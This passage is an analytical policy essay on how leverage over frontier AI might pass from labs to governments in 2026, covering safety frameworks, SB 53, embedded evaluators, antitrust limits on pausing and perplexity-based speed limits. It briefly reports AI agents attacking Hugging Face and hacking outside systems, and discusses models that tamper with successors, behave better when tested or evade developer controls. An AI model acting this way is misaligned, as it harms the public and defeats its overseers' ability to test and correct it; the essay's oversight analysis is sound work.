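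If they are right, governments have more time before hospitals and power grids depend too heavily on AI to turn it off. But passing laws and training inspectors are organisational changes too, so the same friction slows them. Slow adoption would also offer little protection against a dangerous model inside a lab, because the model can help build its successor even if it has no customers.

Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. Improving it makes sense whichever actor loses its leverage first, because stronger computer security or better hospitals would still help after governments could no longer restrain AI.

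### "AI 2027" and "AI 2040"

In "AI 2027", a fictional American company makes most of the early decisions. It automates coding and then AI research during 2027, and China steals one of its models. The US government gets a direct say only that autumn, when a leak reveals that the newest model may be misaligned and officials join executives on an oversight committee. In one ending, the committee continues development and AI eventually takes over, while in the other it slows development, and the United States and China make a deal the following year.

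*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, puts governments first. Its subtitle is "Plan A" because the group recommends this course rather than predicting it. In the scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and governments negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production. One reader objected that the plan seemed to assume that political leaders would share the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and asked why the US government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies.

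The November forecasts make "Plan A" harder to time. If AI can replace human researchers in 2027, a change of political opinion in 2028 would come too late to prevent it. Lifland and colleagues now say the ideal would be an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Developers would therefore have to use their leverage first to give governments time to negotiate.

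## What can developers set up for governments while they still have influence?

If developers lose their leverage first, whatever they give governments has to keep working after that, and after the developers have stopped wanting to help. They have six main things to give:

| Transfer | Example | What officials can do afterwards | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A lab tells a ministry how fast its models are improving | Decide sooner whether to act | It can't withdraw old figures, but it can stop sending new ones |
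| Access | Government testers try a model before its release | Look for dangers that the lab missed | Yes, when the next model is ready |
| Technical tools | A lab hands over its software for testing whether a model could help to make a biological weapon | Run the same test on any model they can reach | No, but the tests go out of date without its help |
| Trained people | Inspectors spend six months with a lab's safety team | Judge a lab's claims without relying on its staff | Only by hiring them |
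| Tested rules | A lab publishes a safety framework and works under it for two years | Write a law with fewer mistakes | No, though it can lobby against the law |
| Consent to binding law | A lab supports a statute that lets officials block a release | Act even when the lab objects | Only if a legislature or court undoes the law |

A legislature can pass a law without companies' consent, but it will probably pass one sooner, and officials can enforce it more easily, if the companies it covers don't oppose it.

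Access is the easiest of these to lose. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. The British government still maintained in a written answer of 3 December, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that the institute tests the world's most capable models before deployment. Both can be true, because the institute can test only the models developers choose to submit.

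Trained inspectors are harder to take back, since a lab can't make them forget what they have learned. But it can offer them better-paid jobs. If a quarter of a team of 20 left each year and the government didn't replace them, about eight would remain after three years.

### From company frameworks to law

Tested rules have gone further than anything else on the list. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, three months later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, but no government could enforce this promise.

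Three later sets of rules gave company frameworks some legal force:

| Rules | What they took from company practice | What they left out | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | A "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", with levels of risk that each company defines | Any duty to sign; common thresholds for risk | Voluntary, but it is a way to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission can now enforce |
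| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | A published framework, which the company must now follow | Compulsory outside audits; a power to block a model | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Much the same, with a state office to oversee it | A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which an earlier version included | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A developer that breaks its framework can therefore be fined, whereas it would only be criticised for breaking a voluntary one. The law also gives California information it used to lack. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use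 internally, including unreleased ones.

SB 53's weak point is that the company writes the framework and can rewrite it. After a material change, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and SB 53 would not have prevented this. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter.

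California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to have yearly outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law that passed a year later mostly requires what the leading companies already did or had promised to do.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends starting with disclosure laws, then using the evidence they produce to write stricter rules. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure and helped to pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar law in Illinois. Amodei now wants governments to require qualified third parties to test models for the most dangerous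 capabilities, and to have the power to block models that fail, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

This is a reasonable way to write rules, but it is slow. About 27 months passed between Anthropic's first framework and SB 53 taking effect. At the same speed, a company practice that began in October 2026 would become law in January 2029.

The federal government has also tried to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long-term ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 or RAISE would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress by late November, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5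 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly when it was almost ready for release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do damage inside the company developing it, for example by tampering with its successor. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

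Admitting embedded evaluators was the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four assessors a month later. Three of the five arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
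| Size and length | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can remove from reports | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
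| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing learned from staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can the evaluator say how the limits affected its findings? | Yes, without revealing what the company removed | Yes | Yes |

METR's researchers have Anthropic laptops and desks, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR's November assessment came mostly from work done before the October announcement, under looser terms. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review of the company's risk report. The October terms are an improvement if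 Anthropic keeps to them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access to OpenAI as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

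The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has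 no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI did all of this voluntarily.

Gyges (2026) criticizes even the Anthropic arrangement, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks.

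Gyges is right about authority, which matters more here than friendships do. Better conflict-of-interest rules could make METR more independent, but METR would still have to leave if Anthropic asked it to. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but a bank examiner can demand records by law, and a bank can't remove an examiner because it dislikes the findings.

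### Who could inherit the evaluators' place

A government could make these arrangements more like bank supervision. It could put its own inspectors in the labs, or license organisations such as METR and give them a legal right to stay there. Amodei has suggested both, and in November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

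The new inspectors would benefit from what evaluators are learning now, such as which records are worth requesting, which staff know about failures, and which redactions hide something important. METR could write this down or let a few officials work alongside its staff. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the findings also went to a government office with security clearance, officials could start learning from them without a new law.

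Governments might not inherit many standards from developers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before there is anything precise to audit. An accountant can check a company's cash against its bank statements, but no comparable method exists for checking that a model won't try to escape human control. A model may also have learned during training to do well on the tests that companies report. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, which they can't easily teach to officials or write into a statute. This is a reason for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that others can find out which methods work.

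### Is a public report any use to a government?

Officials can learn from a public report that they need to act, and some plainly did from METR's assessment. But a ministry that reads the report gets the same information as newspapers and rival labs, and still can't repeat the measurement three months later.

In November, Anthropic refused a request from Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, for METR's report without the redactions. It again cited the risk of helping other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," its head for the UK and Ireland wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). In a reply under the same title, Byrne (2026) pointed out that the risk was a reason not to publish the material, but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence.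 He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December.

Anthropic's concern about rivals is fair, and a large committee could leak the report. Having a small team of cleared officials read it on Anthropic's premises would reduce that risk a good deal. If Anthropic refused that too, concern about rivals would be a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

A report can still help a government build capacity if it describes methods in enough detail to copy. Suppose METR published the questions it asked Anthropic's staff, the records it used and the calculation behind its estimate, but none of the figures. A government with legal access to any lab could then make its own estimate the following month, and other developers would learn little about how to build a better model.

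### Lobbying and regulatory capture

Companies also use their influence to keep governments from getting these powers. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political campaign group with more than $100 million. An early target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored RAISE in the New York legislature. The group said it wanted one national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws. But in February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger regulation.

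The industry is therefore divided, but political spending can still weaken a bill well before a vote. A legislator who expects a multimillion-dollar campaign against her may drop the bill or remove its audit requirements.

Regulatory capture, in which companies shape their regulator's rules in their own interest, is a subtler problem. Some critics say large labs want expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them. If an outside audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million, and less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom the same audit would cost less than 1 per cent of revenue.

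There is better evidence that a large lab might seek a weak rule to keep out a stronger one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The bill would have overridden some state AI laws.

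California's SB 53 uses nearly the same figures to define the risks that a company has to plan for. Anthropic's draft turned them into the minimum that officials would have to show before they could stop a release, and added that the danger must be imminent. If Anthropic was right that the technique behind June's order against Fable 5 revealed only minor flaws, the Commerce Department could not have met the draft's test.

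Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concluded that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. It might also have used up Congress's interest in the subject. The draft would have given the government something new by requiring independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent danger to it within 72 hours. But labs could have paid their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

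Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's existing proposals as a bill. The draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening text shows what compromise it would accept. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

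By the end of November, Amodei went further, saying the government should be able to block both the public release and the internal use of a model that poses an "unacceptable risk", under a defined process that prevents arbitrary decisions. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution," Amodei wrote, because a single company's defection could endanger the public. In September, Amodei had remarked that Anthropic's support for regulation got it accused of regulatory capture. The November position addresses much of the criticism of the draft, but revised bill text that includes this blocking power would address more of it.

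Hiring can also make the separation between regulator and company less clear, and training officials is a poor way to pass leverage to governments if the developer then employs them. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent the agency's commercial information from reaching the company.

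### Would it survive a change of mind?

A simple way to tell a handoff from a favour is to ask what officials could still do if the developer came to regret it. Its chief executive might leave, for example, or its investors might lose patience, and the company might then decide to help governments no more than the law requires.

| Arrangement | After the developer changes its mind |
|---|---|
| Voluntary safety framework | The company rewrites it |
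| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | They lose access; governments keep the published reports |
| Testing by the UK institute | The institute keeps its staff and methods but can't test the next model |
| SB 53 | The company can weaken its framework but must still publish it, follow it and report incidents |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can still demand information, evaluate the model and restrict its sale in the EU |

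By this test, the main handoffs so far are laws, and the American ones give governments more information than control. A developer that regretted SB 53 could also still ask Congress to override it, the way Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws.

An arrangement can also survive for long enough without surviving for good. If a government can replace it before it ends, the developer's change of mind does little harm:

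gap in capacity = time the government needs to replace the arrangement − notice the developer must give

Suppose a lab signed a contract that gave government inspectors the same access as METR, and promised 18 months' notice before ending that access. If Congress needed 18 months from the notice to pass a law and recruit inspectors, there would be no gap in access. With one month's notice, officials would have no access for 17 months.

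## What came of the industry's 2026 requests for governments to take over the pacing of AI?

In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to help them slow down. They wanted pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. By early December the government had granted little of what they asked for, and the companies had begun to propose limits they could set themselves.

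### The July statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. Its one request was for the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

The signatories wanted the means to slow down later, because they thought the world lacked them. This was much less than asking the government to take over, since they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, propose a speed or name anyone to set one. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, added in a personal comment that people have to build tools for slowing down before they need them.

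The signatories said the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might then need to slow development to gain time, but every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Some signatories had reservations about relying on governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

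### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, in the essay that set out his plan for pacing. His two reasons for the change were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

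Amodei's first step was for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic could do this alone, but he also called on governments to make the other companies do the same. If a rival refused, nobody outside that company could verify that it was keeping to any agreed pace.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help with competition law to do this.

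The third step was an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments, which would need China's consent and some means of verification. Amodei listed several possible agreements, according to ABC News. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself would be harder still.

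Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is true only if the other side slows down too. If two countries moving at twice the normal speed agree to drop to one and a half times, but one secretly keeps its old speed, then after a year the honest country will have made 18 months' normal progress and the other 24. A speed limit therefore needs verification almost as good as a full halt does, and inspectors may find it harder to spot a lab slightly over the limit than one still running during a halt.

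Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He backed independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The legal obstacle to Amodei's second step is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning that they don't consider any justification. A deal between rivals to limit their output is a standard example. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to pause looks very much like such a deal.

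The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

| Arrangement | Legal risk under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test holds back another lab's product |
| The labs sign a joint agreement | High; a court might treat it as illegal per se |
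| A statute orders every lab to stop at a set level of capability | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Labs that want a pause to hold need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, verification, and penalties for breaking the deal. These same features would prove to a court that the labs had an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence in an antitrust case. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who had no part in the deal. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has ruled, and a losing defendant pays three times the damage. If a court found that a six-month slowdown had cost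 Anthropic's customers 5 per cent of what they paid, at the third quarter's rate of revenue, the damage would be $1.7 billion, which would triple to $5.1 billion.

The first lawsuit came nine days after Amodei's essay. It accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). By then, the companies' leaders had publicly endorsed the idea of pacing but had not announced a joint limit.

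Felstead suggests two remedies and opposes a general exemption for AI companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which were already reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of condemning it outright. Congress could instead pass the statute in the table's last row, which would be cleaner but is less likely in the near term.

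### The White House's reply

President Trump responded on 14 September with social media posts dismissing fears of runaway AI. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at an event, and told him that the push for a slowdown was politically motivated. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, reports the call. Later that month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's.

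David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the more detailed answer. He said companies that thought they should slow down were free to do so, but should stop asking for something in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He considered making a safe product a basic obligation, which a company shouldn't offer to meet in exchange for relief from antitrust or liability law. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

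Sacks supported standards for transparency and audits, provided the auditors had no ties to AI companies. But he wanted to discipline the industry through product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its products do, rather than through a system of approvals.

Liability works well when the company can pay for the damage. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation above $2 trillion, so its owners would have a strong reason to prevent a $300 billion botnet disaster. But they can't lose more than they own, so liability would give them no more reason to prevent a disaster that cost ten times the company's value than one that cost its full value, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

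Sacks's answer also left the companies with the weakest arrangement in the table, in which each may legally slow down alone but gains no more time than its lead over the nearest rival. Altman had partly agreed with Sacks, since he thought OpenAI could address safety without waiting for an exemption. That is true of testing and security but much less true of an agreed limit on the pace of development.

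Some people who want stricter rules also opposed the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

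- internal monitoring of what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release
- a separate internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

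These controls might catch a dangerous model, but none of them limits how fast a company builds the next one. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committee is supposed to catch this kind of failure, but it can do so only if the warnings reach it.

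Amodei's third step fared no better. By 2 October, about a week after the US and China announced their incident channel, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Xi has been more positive in public, but neither government has agreed to limit the speed of its own developers.

### Limits that labs could adopt themselves

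In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the July signatories, called for industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, its perplexity falls from 7.4 to 6.7. Since lower perplexity is better, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

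Each lab would promise not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures back to GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure for such a limit. He also quoted a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but preferred it to a limit on compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute limit would miss.

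A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the general idea on OpenAI's behalf. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on limits that change over time, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

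Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) raised three objections to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Labs could also easily game it. Finally, a limit would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where gains don't show up in loss.

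Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast capability would still grow under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading labs, 12 months of progress would take about 23 months under a perplexity limit, with a range of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov was unsure that the result would transfer to those labs, especially once a limit had left them with no other way to improve.

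Even so, an 11-month delay would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research. So although perplexity is a poor measure of danger, it might still be useful as one limit among several.

The legal problem remains. A lab that sets and publishes its own limit is probably safe, but several labs that discuss a limit and then all adopt it have something close to the joint agreement in the table. A promise between American labs also wouldn't cover DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

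### Congress before and after the elections

Members of Congress had shown more interest than the White House. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of advanced AI under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, said AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026). Her remark was partly a criticism of the administration's unpublished framework for testing models.

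In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing with audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the frontier generally. In September he had treated limits on pace mainly as something for companies and governments to coordinate, but now he wanted them in a statute. A statute would also solve the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying the law.

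Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A committee could subpoena the unpublished testing framework, or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, without the president's approval.

A speed limit, by contrast, would face several obstacles. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan and her colleagues would have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which Democrats almost certainly can't reach without Republicans. The antitrust agencies could issue new guidance without Congress, but they are part of his administration.

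But Trump has changed course before. He signed June's executive order less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one that worried him (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). He may accept a law after another serious incident or as part of a budget deal. Until then, the new Congress can give the public more information about AI but can't slow its development.

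### What exists now that did not in June

| Capacity | June 2026 | Early December 2026 | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in leading labs | No | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI on narrower terms | The companies |
| Published loss figures that outsiders can compare | No | From OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company, for future models |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | No | Announced | Either government |
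| Federal review of models before release | A new voluntary framework | The same framework, with more practice in using it | The president |
| Legal protection for labs that agree to slow down | No | No | |
| Power to enforce a limit on pace | No | No | |

Governments gained very little of the new capacity in the table. Only the incident channel belongs to them, and it doesn't affect the pace of AI development. The companies control the evaluators and the figures, and the federal review began before the July statement, so the request didn't cause it. The episode mostly failed to transfer leverage to governments. It did more to get companies to commit themselves, since Altman promised embedded evaluators soon after Amodei did, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response to Pachocki's.

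### Did the companies expect to be refused?

A cynical explanation is that companies ask for rules they know won't come. By promising to slow down as soon as the government arranges it, a lab can look responsible, keep going at full speed and blame Washington. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already ahead.

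Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't think it matters much. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and that the industry can't be trusted to police itself. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties.

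Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The companies have also done some things that didn't depend on Washington, and they did more than they needed to just to look careful. Anthropic let METR in, OpenAI put off its public offering, and both published figures that help their competitors.

None of these steps required a lab to slow down, though. Anthropic's draft bill in October contained no speed limit either, although the company was publicly calling for pacing. I think the evidence suggests that the companies sincerely want a slowdown that applies to everyone but are much less willing to slow down alone. Legislators can write the limit that Amodei asked for without settling the question of motives, and then see whether Anthropic lobbies for it.

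### Did they ask too late?

By September 2026 Anthropic had much to gain from a slowdown that preserved its position, so people had good reason to be suspicious of its request. But a request from a lab that was behind would have been suspect too, because it would gain time to catch up. Asking in 2023 would have avoided some of this suspicion, since much less money was at stake, but there was much less evidence of danger then. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, did ask for a six-month pause that year. It collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

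The delay did more harm to the July request, which was for tools. If a chip inspectorate takes 18 months to set up, a government that started in September 2023, when Anthropic published its first safety policy, would have had one by March 2025. A government that started in July 2026 would have one in January 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers.

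Amodei's reason for not pausing in 2023 was that researchers could learn little from weak models. That doesn't apply to a chip register, which officials can compile however capable the models are. In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Anyone who believes institutions are that slow should first ask for the measures that take them longest. Amodei called for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, but the laws Anthropic later supported were mostly about disclosure. Other companies resisted regulation more than Anthropic did. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California bill that would have made them hire outside auditors, though two years later all three promised Trump that they would have outside auditors.

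## What happened when earlier holders of power tried to pass it on?

People who briefly controlled a dangerous technology have tried to hand that control to others. Physicists and the US government tried with nuclear weapons, and biologists tried with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Governments, with late help from a chemical company, tried with the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

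| | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had leverage | The bomb's scientists, then the US government | The few biologists who could do the experiments | Chemical companies, above all DuPont, and their governments |
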